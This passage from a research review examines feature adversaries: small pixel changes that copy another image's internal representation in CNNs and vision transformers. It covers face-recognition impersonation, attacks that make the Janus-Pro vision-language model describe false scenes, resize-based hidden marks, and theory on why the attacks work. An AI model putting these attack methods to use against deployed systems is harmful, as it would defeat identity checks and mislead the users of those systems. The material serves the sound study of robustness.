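That conclusion is a little too strong. Both tests use the guide as their reference point, so a copy that ends up very near the guide will almost certainly pass them. The tests can still detect some differences, since feature adversaries made with a single gradient step fitted the Gaussian model noticeably worse. But 15 points can define at most 14 directions of spread, and FC7 has 4,096 dimensions. A small peculiarity in the remaining directions would barely affect the score, and Li and Li found extreme values in adversarial images along directions of low variance.

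### The same tests on label adversaries

Sabour and colleagues also made label adversaries with the method of Szegedy and colleagues and ran similar tests on them. A label adversary has no guide, so they compared each one with its nearest natural neighbour. Feature adversaries had nearly the same rank as their nearest neighbours, but the ranks of label adversaries were only weakly correlated with those of their neighbours. A Gaussian model around the nearest neighbour also fit the label adversaries poorly. So label adversaries get a class's label without being represented like that class's images.

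The clearest comparison is the overlap between the units active for an adversary and those active for its source. A unit is active if its output is above zero after ReLU. The researchers divided the number of units active for both images by the number active for at least one, so identical sets would score 100%.

| Layer | Active units shared with source, feature adversary | Active units shared with source, label adversary |
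|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 78% | 94% |
| Conv3 | 60% | 85% |
| Conv5 | 33% | 70% |
| FC7 | 12% | 39% |

The total number of active units in Conv5 hardly changed under either attack, so the scores there can be converted into the share of the source's active units that stayed active. The feature attack's score of 33% means that it switched off about half of those units and switched on about as many others. The label attack's score of 70% means that about 82% of the source's active units stayed active.

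This fits the aims of the two attacks, since a label attack can succeed while most of the source's pattern stays in place, but a feature attack has to replace that pattern. Someone who checked only the final label could not tell the two apart, but checking the nearest neighbours in FC7 would make the label adversary look strange and the feature adversary look ordinary.

Two things weaken the comparison. The label attack looks for a small change that is just enough to produce the label, while the feature attack uses whatever the pixel limit allows, so part of the gap probably comes from the size of the change. Sabour and colleagues also don't report the overlap for two unrelated photographs. Without that figure it is hard to know whether 12% in FC7 means that nothing of the source is left or that a good deal still is. (They tested whether a linear approximation of the network, or the training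 itself, explains feature adversaries, and neither seems to.)

### Where the search failed

The attack did not always work on low-resolution images and hand-drawn characters. On LeNet, a small early convolutional network, it succeeded with some handwritten digits from MNIST and some of the tiny colour photographs in CIFAR-10. For other images, Sabour and colleagues had to raise the limit on pixel changes until traces of the guide, which the attack is meant to hide, showed in the altered image.

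The paper left the cause to future work and listed network depth, receptive field size and the type of image as candidates. Image size is another plausible one. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 input values and an MNIST digit has 784, compared with 154,587 for a Caffenet input. With fewer values to adjust, the attacker has far fewer ways to reach a given set of outputs without changing some of those values a lot.

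Size can't explain the failures in FC7 on the Caffenet copy retrained on photographic styles, because its input images were as large as before.

### Impersonating faces

Face recognition was the first large test outside object classification. A face recognition system usually has to handle people who weren't in its network's training data, so it can't rely on the network's own labels. It discards the network's last layer, stores an average representation of each enrolled person (a template), and accepts a new photograph if the photograph's representation is close enough to the template. Rozsa and colleagues asked whether such a system is easier or harder to fool than an end-to-end classifier, which names the person directly.

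They built both systems from the same network, VGG Face, trained on 1.8 million photographs of 2,622 people. They made the templates from one half of each person's test photographs and compared the other half with every template. That gave about 130,000 comparisons of a person with their own template and 341 million with somebody else's. They used these comparisons to set the acceptance thresholds at a false-accept rate of 0.001.

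Twelve impostors, each represented by one photograph, then tried to pass as everyone else in the dataset. Six of them were in the dataset and had 2,621 targets each. The other six were outsiders with 2,622 targets each, for a total of about 31,000 attempts on each system. The table gives results for the six outsiders. A similarity score of 1 means the image is identical to the original.

| System | What LOTS copied | Success | Mean similarity to original |
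|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end classifier | Ideal label scores for the target | 98.4% | 0.983 |
| End-to-end classifier | Target's template in FC7 | 98.3% | 0.987 |
| Euclidean distance to template | Target's template in FC7 | 100% | 0.990 |
| Cosine distance to template | Target's template in FC7 | 100% | 0.992 |

The systems that compare deep features were easier to fool. Every attempt succeeded, and the changes were less visible. The cosine system was the easiest to fool. It was also the more accurate of the two on ordinary photographs, and Rozsa and colleagues note with regret that developers prefer it for that reason. They found no clear difference between impostors from inside and outside the dataset. Individual faces mattered more. An actor with a very distinctive face needed more visible changes than the others.

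It is less clear how much of this is due to the features themselves, because some of the gap comes from the decision rule. At a false-accept rate of one in a thousand, an average impostor who changes nothing will already match two or three of the 2,622 templates. An attack on the distance systems can stop as soon as it gets under that fairly generous threshold, whereas an attack on the classifier must make the target outscore 2,621 other people. The few failed attacks on the classifier may not be evidence of robustness either. For each impostor, the attack failed on between 41 and 45 targets, who were mostly the same people every time. Rozsa and colleagues suspect that the classifier has trouble recognising these people at all.

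The study covers one network and one threshold. The researchers expected LOTS to succeed at stricter thresholds too, but perhaps only with visible changes. Many systems pass the features through one more learned projection before comparing them, but the researchers could not test this step because the projection for VGG Face was not public.

### Vision transformers

Many current image encoders are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates every patch's list with a weighted mixture of the others, and the final output is one list for the whole image, called its embedding. The embedding is a representation in the sense used so far, so the formula for a feature adversary applies unchanged. CLIP-family encoders are trained alongside a text encoder so that an image and a matching caption get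 similar embeddings.

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) had already described pairs of images that look completely different to a person but have nearly identical learned features. Salman, Shams and Liu looked for such pairs in transformers in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024). Their main target was the image encoder of ImageBind, a CLIP-type model with 630 million weights that turns 150,528 colour values into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. They minimised the squared distance to the guide's embedding by plain gradient descent, over 3,000 to 25,000 steps depending on the step size.

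In one set of examples, imperceptible changes to photographs of cats made their embeddings match those of a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda and a zebra, and ImageBind classified them as those subjects. In another, altered pictures of a church, golf carts, a flower pot, a cauliflower and a strawberry all had nearly the same embedding as one photograph of a boy with a fish. The procedure also worked on smaller CLIP encoders and on five other transformers trained in different ways (BEiT, DeiT, Swin, ViTMAE and ViTMSN).

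This evidence is broad but not very precise. Salman and colleagues set no pixel limit and relied on small steps to keep the changes small. They mostly show examples and report no success rate over a fixed set of pairs. Their work makes it very likely that feature adversaries exist for transformers generally, but it does not show how often a search within δ = 10 would succeed.

*Unaligning Everything* (Salman, Shams and Liu, 2024) measured a variant in which the target is the embedding of a piece of text. The study altered ImageNet photographs to match 992 toxic comments of one to three tokens (words or pieces of words). ImageBind then assigned every altered photograph to the intended comment. The largest change to any pixel averaged 0.09 for one-token comments and 0.03 for three-token comments. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as seems likely, that is 23 and 8 steps out of 255. The one-token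 attacks would therefore on average exceed the limit of 10 that Sabour and colleagues used, although only at a small share of the pixels. The typical change was one to two steps. The perfect score also depends on a mild criterion, since the intended comment only has to score higher than the other candidates.

The tests with a fixed pixel limit come from medicine. In *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025) altered medical images to bring their embeddings closer to another image's, clipping every pixel to the allowed range after each step. They used two transformers, MIL-VT for retinal photographs and MedViT for images of blood cells and skin lesions.

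| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Cosine similarity to target | Cosine similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, five grades of disease | 81.3% | 5–6% | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Retina, healthy or diseased | 87.2% | 26–27% | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Blood cells | 91.1% | 17.8% | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Skin lesions | 74.3% | 51.5% | 0.87 | 0.28 |

Between 73% and 86% of the altered retina images received the target's true label. This measure is stricter than the one behind Caffenet's 95%, because it uses the target's correct label and the retina classifier gets only 81% of unaltered images right, so even a perfect copy would often miss. Raising the pixel limit on the retina images from 0.02 to 0.10 (from about 5 steps to about 25 if the scale runs from 0 to 1) changed the success rate by at most one percentage point.

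The accuracy figures for blood cells and skin lesions need some caution because, in both sets, the share of images that kept their correct label and the share that took the target's label add up to more than 100%. That is impossible if every target has a different label from its source, so some pairs may have shared a label, or the two figures may come from different images.

Shams and colleagues describe their matches as close, but the matches look looser than those in Caffenet. They report cosine similarities rather than distance ratios. If the embeddings all have the same length and the target is about as far from the original as the altered image is, the similarities in the table correspond roughly to distance ratios of 0.3 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 for FC7 at δ = 10. The accuracy figures show that the classifier's label can change completely at such distances.

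The same approach works when a language model reads the encoder's output. In *DeepSeek on a Trip*, Islam, Jacob Chacko and colleagues (2025) attacked Janus-Pro 7B, an open model from DeepSeek that answers questions about images. They altered images so that the average of their patch embeddings matched that of a target image, and a separate language model then judged whether Janus's answers described things from the target. For photographs from the COCO collection, the judge found false content in 98% of answers to general open questions about the altered images, compared with 1% for the originals. For images made by DALL·E 3 the gap was smaller, 85.5% against 36%, because Janus often gave wrong answers about the unaltered images too.

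These changes were larger than in the medical tests. The typical pixel changed by about 6 levels out of 255, and by about 21 when the attackers used a larger step size. Islam and colleagues set no pixel limit and ran the search until the embeddings reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 or the search reached 10,000 steps. Their results show that a feature adversary can make a model describe a false scene, but it is less certain that it can do so without visibly changing the image.

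*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) starts from a blank canvas and changes a sparse set of pixels until the image's similarity to a chosen target, as measured by the encoder, is higher than that of natural examples. People see no recognisable content in the result. These images aren't feature adversaries, because there is no photograph to preserve, but they show that a high similarity score doesn't require recognisable content.

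The main finding from 2015 therefore holds on transformers too. Small changes can move an image's representation most of the way to that of an unrelated image, and the label changes to match. None of these transformer studies repeats the neighbour counts or the Gaussian test, so it remains open whether the copies pass as natural representations on transformers. The encoder's training also matters. When *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) searched freely for images that matched an original image's embedding, ordinary CLIP encoders gave uninterpretable pictures, while encoders trained to resist attacks gave recognisable versions of the original.

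Salman and colleagues argue that any later model that uses the embeddings will treat images with matched embeddings alike. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, point out that such matches are approximate, and prove that some classifier can distinguish any two inputs that differ at all when they reach a model. They constructed exact matches with a different method, hiding changes that vanish when software shrinks the image before it reaches the network. A feature adversary leaves a small difference in the representation that a later model could in principle detect.

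### What these tests cannot show

All of these attackers computed gradients on the network they then tested, and an image made for one network may have little effect on another. Islam and colleagues also tested their COCO images on Janus-Pro 1B, a smaller model from the same family. A standard measure of overlap with the correct description fell from 0.43 to 0.17 on the 7B model but only from 0.19 to 0.16 on the 1B model, where the score had less room to fall because the descriptions were already poorer. Sabour and colleagues found that other networks misclassified 54% of their images but usually didn't give them the guide's label.

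A failed white-box attack proves less than a successful one, because the search may have missed a better image. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) reports that attacks on detectors of AI-generated images never succeeded more than 62% of the time when the detector used the encoder DINOv2, even when the attacker had full access. These attacks tried to change the detector's verdict, not to copy another image's representation. The paper attributes the result to the stability of DINOv2's features, which may be right. Encoders clearly differ in how easily attackers can fool them, but the 62% figure only measures the attacks that the researchers tried, and a better attack might succeed more often.

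In the experiments, the altered image went into the network as a digital file, usually at exactly the network's input size. A working system may crop, shrink or compress the picture first, or photograph a real face with a camera, and each of these steps can disturb changes of a few brightness levels. An attacker may also not know which encoder the system uses or which layer it reads.

The tests also don't measure how often a network confuses ordinary images, because every colliding pair here took hundreds or thousands of steps aimed at producing a collision. Salman and colleagues conclude that models with this weakness should not be used in critical applications. That follows if someone might tamper with the images, but otherwise accuracy on ordinary images is a better guide, such as the retina classifier's 81% before anyone altered its inputs.

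## Why small pixel changes can copy another image's filter outputs

A feature adversary can exist only if the chosen layer reacts strongly to some differences that people can't see and hardly at all to others that are obvious to people. Most explanations of adversarial images come from research on label adversaries, which require only the strong reaction to differences people can't see, so these explanations may not apply to feature adversaries.

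### Too much linearity

In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that adversarial images exist because networks are too linear. Suppose one filter covers a whole Caffenet input of 154,587 colour values, and every weight is +1 or −1. If an attacker raises each value with a +1 weight by one brightness level and lowers each value with a −1 weight by one level, the filter's output rises by 154,587. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically change the output by about 393, the square root of 154,587. If a whole network behaves roughly like one weighted sum, many invisible changes can add up to a large effect.

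Sabour and colleagues tested whether this explains feature adversaries. They replaced the network up to layer k with its linear approximation at the source image:

```
φ_k(I) ≈ φ_k(I_s) + J · (I − I_s)
```

Here J is the Jacobian, which lists how much each output changes for a tiny change in each colour value. The researchers ran the usual attack on this approximation with the usual pixel limit. For FC7, the resulting images stayed at least 80% of the starting distance from the guide. The full attack reduced the distance to 12% of its starting value in FC7 at δ = 10, and to 50% or less even in Conv2 once δ reached 20.

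ReLU is probably a large part of the reason. If a unit's output is zero for the source, a tiny change to the image usually leaves it at zero, so the unit is always off in the approximation. If the source and the guide activate entirely different FC7 units with equal overall strength, the best the approximation can do is switch off the source's units, which gives a distance ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71. The real attack also switches on the guide's units, which is why its images share so few active FC7 units with the source.

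The test rules out only one version of the linear explanation, in which a single linear approximation at the source is good enough for the whole attack. The full attack computes a new gradient at every step, so a network that is nearly linear over short distances but not over longer ones would fail this test and still be easy to attack.

### Untrained networks

If training caused the weakness, an untrained network shouldn't have it. To test this, Sabour and colleagues ran the same attack on two versions of Caffenet with random weights. The first had weights drawn from the distribution that its training starts from. For the second, an orthonormal version, they adjusted the random weights so that the filters in a layer were perpendicular to one another and equally long.

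| Layer and pixel limit | Distance ratio, trained | Distance ratio, orthonormal random | Distance ratio, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2, δ = 10 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| FC7, δ = 5 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| FC7, δ = 10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| FC7, δ = 25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

In FC7, the orthonormal network is as easy to attack as the trained one. The plain random network is harder to attack when the pixel limit is small, but the gap closes by δ = 25. So feature adversaries don't depend on anything a network learns from photographs, and Sabour and colleagues suggest that the architecture may be a significant factor.

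Training does seem to matter in Conv2, where the trained network is clearly the easiest to attack. The paper reports a gap of at most 10% there between the trained and orthonormal networks, but its figures show up to 14 percentage points. A distance ratio also doesn't show how far apart the source and guide originally were. If a random network gives all photographs rather similar outputs, copying one of them is less of an achievement than in a trained network.

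### Theorems about random networks

Theorems proved since 2020 show that small changes to an image can flip the decision of a random network. These theorems concern networks that output a single number and classify the image by that number's sign.

The argument is easiest to follow for a network that computes a single weighted sum, w·x, where x is an image with n colour values and w is a list of n random weights. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so w·x is typically only about |w||x|/√n. Moving the image in the direction of w changes the output by |w| per unit of distance, so a move of about |x|/√n is enough to flip the sign. For a Caffenet input, that is about 0.25% of |x|.

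For a real network, a proof also has to show that the gradient stays roughly the same over that short distance. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves this for fully connected ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any given image and most random choices of weights, following the gradient for a distance of about |x|/√n, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the network's output.

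They also ran a small experiment on trained networks with two to eight layers that separated odd from even handwritten digits. They scaled the digits so that |x|/√n was 1. For most of the 1,000 digits they attacked, the distance needed was a few units, which is larger than the theorem's scale but not by much.

Bubeck and others (2021) proved the result for two-layer networks without requiring the layers to narrow. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended it to any fixed depth, as long as no layer is exponentially wider than another, and showed that a single gradient step is enough to find the adversarial image. They also found that if the depth grows polynomially with the input size, a random ReLU network computes a nearly constant function, which has no adversarial images.

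In their view, these networks are vulnerable because they are "very close to linear" around each image. This is compatible with Sabour and colleagues' seemingly opposite finding, because a network can be almost linear over small changes and far from linear over the much larger ones they used. If an image's colour values are typically around 100, changing all of them by 10 changes the image by about 10% of its size, roughly 40 times the 0.25% above. The theorems also cover only random networks, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained ones stay nearly linear.

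Measurements on untrained networks agree with the theory. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports attacks on 200 random networks for each input dimension n, at 10 random inputs each. In fully connected networks, the distance to the nearest adversarial input, relative to the input's norm, shrank in proportion to 1/√n. Distances in a simple convolutional network also followed the predicted scaling.

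Convolutional networks are harder to analyse because they reuse the same weights at every position, so they contain much less randomness for their size. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) addresses this with a geometric argument. It treats the channel values at each position as a vector and applies the same rotation to all the vectors. A random network has no preferred direction, so on average it treats all rotated versions of an input alike. In a space with many dimensions, almost every rotation is close to some member of any sizeable set of rotations. So if the network's output has the opposite sign for a fair share of the rotated inputs, one of those inputs is almost certainly close to the original.

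This argument proves that adversarial inputs exist but gives no way to find them, and the distance it guarantees is larger than necessary. In the worst case, that distance depends on the number of channels at each position, not on the total number of input values.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, removed both weaknesses in February 2026. Their theorem assumes:

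- a fixed number of convolutional layers, followed by one fully connected output
- random weights from a normal distribution
- a number of channels that grows by at most a constant factor from one layer to the next, is at least of the order of the logarithm of the number of positions, and never exceeds the number of positions
- a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU itself but includes smooth versions of it.

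For an input whose values all lie between −1 and 1, a single gradient step of bounded length then flips the sign with at least 95% probability. If most of the values aren't close to zero, the step's length is of order |x|/√n, which is essentially the smallest possible.

Suppose that the output has absolute value at most a, that the gradient at the input has length at least C, and that the gradient changes by at most C/3 anywhere within a distance of 2a/C. The gradient's length then stays at least 2C/3 throughout that region. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign must flip. Showing that a single step is enough takes a little more work. The hard part is proving the three assumptions. To bound the change in the gradient, Daniely and Mehalel used a Fourier decomposition to split each convolution into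 many small independent pieces.

Caffenet doesn't meet the assumptions because it uses ReLU and pooling. A colour photograph also has only three channels, fewer than the logarithm of its 51,529 positions, which is about 11. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU.

The bigger limitation is that all these theorems are about changing an output, which is a much weaker result than copying a representation. Flipping a sign requires pushing one number past zero, while copying FC7 requires setting 4,096 numbers to chosen values.

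Copying many outputs takes a larger pixel change than copying one. As a rough estimate, in a linear layer with n input values and k random outputs, where k is less than n, the smallest change that copies a guide's outputs exactly is about √(k/n) of the full pixel difference between the source and the guide. This is 0.25% for one output and 16% for 4,096 outputs, the number in FC7. If two photographs typically differ by 80 levels per colour value, an exact copy of 4,096 outputs would need changes of about 13 levels, which is close to the pixel limits that Sabour and colleagues used.

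The number of outputs doesn't fully explain how easy a layer is to copy. Norm2, a smaller layer computed from Conv2, has 43,264 outputs and Conv3 has 64,896. By this estimate Norm2 should be easier to copy, but Sabour and colleagues got closer to the guide in Conv3.

### Superposition

A different explanation starts from how trained networks represent features. Here a feature is a property such as "has fur", whereas in "feature adversary" the word means the layer's outputs. Many researchers think that a layer represents each property as a direction in its space of outputs. A layer with 512 outputs has room for only 512 perpendicular directions. If it represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, and activating one feature partly activates others. This arrangement, called superposition, works on ordinary images because few features are active at once, so the interference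 stays small.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) worked out how an attacker can exploit this interference. Their simplest network receives evidence for several classes as a list of numbers x. It compresses the list into a smaller layer h = Wx and gives class c the score w_c·h, where w_c is the class's direction in that layer. The correct answer is the class with the most evidence. An attacker wants to raise the score of class t above that of class s with a change r of length at most ε.

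1. The gap between the two scores is (w_t − w_s)·h.
2. The change r moves h by Wr, so it moves the gap by (w_t − w_s)·Wr.
3. This equals g·r, where g = Wᵀ(w_t − w_s), so g has one number for each input.
4. The product g·r can't exceed |g| times |r| (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so it is at most ε|g|.
5. It reaches that maximum when r points in the same direction as g.

The best attack therefore changes input i in proportion to v_i·(w_t − w_s), where v_i is the direction that input i has in the layer. In the trained networks, v_i and w_i were nearly the same. The attack would change only the evidence for s and t if all the directions were perpendicular, but when they overlap, it also changes the evidence for unrelated classes.

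The same idea can produce an exact feature adversary. Suppose a layer with only two outputs represents five classes as directions spaced 72° apart around a circle. The source has the most evidence for class 1, and the guide has the most for class 2.

```
evidence for class     1      2      3      4      5     layer outputs
source               0.75   0.25   0.25   0.25   0.25    0.50   0.00
guide                0.25   0.75   0.25   0.25   0.25    0.15   0.48
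direction g         -0.69   0.69   1.12   0.00  -1.12
source + 0.2 × g     0.61   0.39   0.47   0.25   0.03    0.15   0.48
```

The attacked input still has the most evidence for class 1, but its layer outputs are exactly the guide's. The largest changes are to classes 3 and 5, which have nothing to do with either image. With five outputs and perpendicular directions, only the guide itself would have the guide's outputs. This may be why people see no trace of the guide in a feature adversary. The attacker doesn't have to add any of the guide's content, only small amounts of many other things that happen to push the layer the same way. (Because the five directions are evenly spaced, the best label attack also leads exactly to the guide, which isn't true in general.)

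Stevinson and colleagues checked the formula against attacks found by ordinary gradient search. The cosine similarity between the predicted changes and those the search found was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored about 0. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

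They then trained vision transformers on small photographs, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each attack, they used only the class directions to predict how the scores of all the uninvolved classes would move, and compared this with how far the attack's pixel changes pushed towards each of those classes. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a layer of 2 dimensions, where the classes are crowded together, and only 0.16 with a layer of 10, where they aren't. The 2-dimensional layer is rather artificial, since it cut the classifier's accuracy from 89% to 59%. But networks without a narrow layer behaved similarly when the researchers increased weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small, because it made the networks use fewer dimensions.

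Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer in the training data, the networks represented more of them and became more vulnerable to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability when the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Training the networks on attacked inputs reduced superposition.

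Nobody can directly count the features in a real network, so they applied sparse autoencoders to ResNet18, an image classifier, and counted the active features for 100,000 images of each kind. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's outputs as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

| Stage of ResNet18 | Ordinary images | One-step attack | Repeated gradient attack |
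|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

Attacked images activate more features at every stage, and the repeated attack nearly triples the number at the last stage. (Gorton and Lewis corrected an early version of their plot, which had exaggerated the difference.) We would expect this increase if attacks work by activating many interfering features at once. It could also occur because the autoencoders, which learned from ordinary images, need more dictionary entries to describe any unusual pattern of outputs.

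These were all label attacks. A good feature adversary has nearly the same outputs as its guide, an ordinary photograph, so an autoencoder should find about as many active features for both in the targeted layer. Older measurements are weak evidence that the two kinds of attack differ in this way. In Caffenet's FC7, the share of active units differed from the source's by 13 percentage points for label adversaries and by 7 for feature adversaries, though the second figure varied a lot between images.

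### Lost information

In the five-class example, the attacked input and the guide differ by 0.36 in their evidence for both class 1 and class 2, but the layer's outputs don't reflect this difference. A feature adversary can differ from its guide in this way because the layer discards some of the information in its input. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues argued in 2018 that this is a general fault of classifiers, which they called excessive invariance. They showed that one can change what an image depicts without changing a network's hidden activations, and partly blamed the standard training loss, which doesn't push a network to use all the evidence for a class once some of it is enough.

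How much information about an image a layer discards depends on the layer's depth. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added random noise to a layer's outputs for a photograph, then searched for an image whose outputs best matched the noisy version. They measured the noise by correlation distance, which is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for unrelated ones. In the lower layers of VGG19, a convolutional classifier, they could add noise up to a distance of 0.7 and still recover the photograph to within a pixel distance of 0.1. Results were similar in the lower layers of the transformers CLIP and DINOv2 and in the middle layers of DINOv2. Recovery was worse in late layers.

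The early and middle layers of these networks keep most of an image's detail, so lost information can't be the main reason attacks make progress there. It is a more plausible explanation for late layers, where the attack also works best.

A layer's outputs can survive a lot of random noise, even though a tiny change to the pixels can redirect them, because the noise moves them mostly in directions that no image can produce. The closest match is therefore still the original photograph. Changing the pixels, however, always gives outputs that some image produces. The result also depends on the kind of image. The method failed completely on images of pure noise, perhaps because it normally favours natural-looking pictures.

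Information can also disappear before the image reaches the first filter, when software shrinks it to the size that the network expects. This is how Cakiroglu and colleagues made their exact matches. The software computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of old ones. In a common version of bicubic resizing to half width, the weights on eight neighbouring pixels are −3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9 and −3, all divided by 256. Now add 20, −60, 60 and −20 to the first four of those pixels:

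```
20×(−3) + (−60)×(−9) + 60×29 + (−20)×111  =  −60 + 540 + 1740 − 2220  =  0
```

The new pixel doesn't change, and neither do its neighbours, because their weighted sums also come to zero. Repeating the pattern down several rows draws a mark that people can see in the full-size image but that disappears when the image is shrunk for the network. Cakiroglu and colleagues used such marks to make pairs of images with different correct answers, such as a counting question where one image has three marks and the other has two. A model given only the shrunken images can't do better than chance on these pairs, however much reasoning it does.

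Every resizing method of this type, which stores its weights as whole numbers, provably has patterns that vanish when the image is resized, but the patterns don't always fit within the range of pixel values. For example, Lanczos resizing to half size, another common method, would need a pixel change of at least 63,150. The construction worked for 17 of the 20 bicubic settings tested. All 17 shrink the image by a whole-number factor, which rarely happens to ordinary images by chance.

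These collisions are perfect, but they don't explain feature adversaries, because they can hide only a narrow family of patterns and don't make a car look like a dog to a network. Sabour and colleagues also found their images at the network's own input size, so no shrinking was involved.

### Which explanations compete

The attack copies Caffenet's FC7 outputs almost as well when the network's weights are random as when they are trained. This is the strongest evidence against any explanation that relies on what a network has learned, because a network with random weights has learned no patterns. One well-known explanation of this kind is that networks pick up patterns in their training images that predict the label but that small changes can destroy. It may still explain much about label attacks on trained networks.

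The same evidence counts against superposition as the main cause of feature adversaries, at least if superposition means an arrangement of learned features. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary, which fits the random-weight test. A random layer with fewer outputs than inputs also has overlapping directions, though they don't represent anything. Superposition could then explain which directions an attack on a trained network uses, while the overlap itself comes from having too few dimensions.

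The linearity and superposition explanations are compatible. Stevinson and colleagues' derivation assumes a linear network, and they argue that linearity makes gradient attacks possible while the arrangement of features determines which directions are sensitive. Only the claim that one linear approximation explains the whole attack conflicts with the evidence. A close copy requires both sensitivity and lost information, because the layer must respond to small changes in the source and be insensitive to most of the remaining differences between the result and the guide.

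It is less clear how much each of these contributes in a large trained network. Neither superposition study tried to copy a guide's representation, and the theorems about random networks cover only a single output. A useful experiment would run the feature attack on networks like those of Stevinson and colleagues while varying the width of the narrow layer. If the distance ratio depended only on the width, and not on how the features were arranged, superposition would explain little beyond what the number of outputs already explains.

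## Transfer to networks the attacker has not seen

An attacker often has no access to the network they want to fool, and has to make the image on another one. Sabour and colleagues tried this with the same 100 pairs of source and guide images on each of six networks. On average, the other networks misclassified 54% of the images made on any one network, but they seldom gave the guide's label. The 54% includes any image that the other network would have mislabelled without the attack, so the attack's own effect is somewhat smaller.

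### Why attackers turned to the middle layers

In 2014, Yosinski and others found that networks trained on similar data learn layers that can be reused in one another, and that layers become more specialised towards particular classes with depth. This suggested that a change aimed at a middle layer might carry over better than one aimed at the class scores. In 2019, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, turned the idea into an attack and spelled out what has to be true for it to work:

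- Moving a layer's outputs must be enough to change the label, although the attack never uses the label.
- The two networks must have learned similar features, so that disturbing a feature in one disturbs it in the other.
- The classes must lie in similar directions from one another in both networks. Otherwise a step towards "plane" in one network is a step towards something else in the other.

A feature adversary must meet the last condition, unlike an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label. The 2015 result suggests that this is the condition that fails.

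### Pulling one layer towards a guide

Inkawhich and colleagues call their method the Activation Attack. It minimises the Euclidean distance to a guide's outputs in one layer, as Sabour and colleagues did, but searches differently. The attacker repeats these steps ten times:

1. Compute the gradient of the distance and divide it by the sum of its absolute values.
2. Add the result to a running total of the gradients from all earlier steps (the momentum).
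3. Move every colour value by a tenth of the pixel limit, in the direction that the sign of the total indicates.

The momentum smooths out gradients that swing from step to step. The guide comes from a small library of photographs. The attacker picks a wrong class at random and uses the photograph from that class with outputs furthest from the source's.

The tests used only original images that both networks classified correctly, so ordinary errors don't inflate the results. The table below gives the results for adversarial images tested on ResNet-50, with each pixel value changed by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 18 levels out of 255. The baseline is a label attack that also uses momentum and won a 2017 competition.

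| Images and source network | Attack | Any wrong label | Intended label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | Label attack | 84% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | Activation Attack, layer 21 | 91% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | Label attack | 76% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | Activation Attack, layer 6 | 81% | 56% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | Label attack | 48% | 2.3% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | Activation Attack, layer 7 | 81% | 2.6% |

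On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the guide's label often transfers to unseen networks. On ImageNet, the attack causes far more errors than the label attack but almost never produces the intended label. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this to the ImageNet networks, which are less accurate, mislabeling about a quarter of ordinary photographs, and may arrange their classes differently.

That is probably only part of the reason. Among the ImageNet images that got the intended label on DenseNet-121, 8.6% also got it on ResNet-50. ResNet-50 gave the intended label to only 2.6% of all the images, so DenseNet-121 gave it to at most 30% of them (2.57 divided by 8.63). The copy therefore usually failed to produce the label even on DenseNet-121, the network that the attacker could read. Layer 7 is fairly early, and early layers are hard to copy. The attack also took only ten steps, whereas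 Sabour and colleagues allowed 500 iterations.

The best layer was deep in the CIFAR-10 version of DenseNet-121, in the middle of VGG19, and in the early to middle part of the ImageNet version of DenseNet-121. The curves of success against depth had the same shape whichever network received the images, so an attacker can choose the layer by testing on a second network of their own. The best layers tended to be ones in which the classes were already well separated, but Inkawhich and colleagues found no conclusive explanation for which layers worked best.

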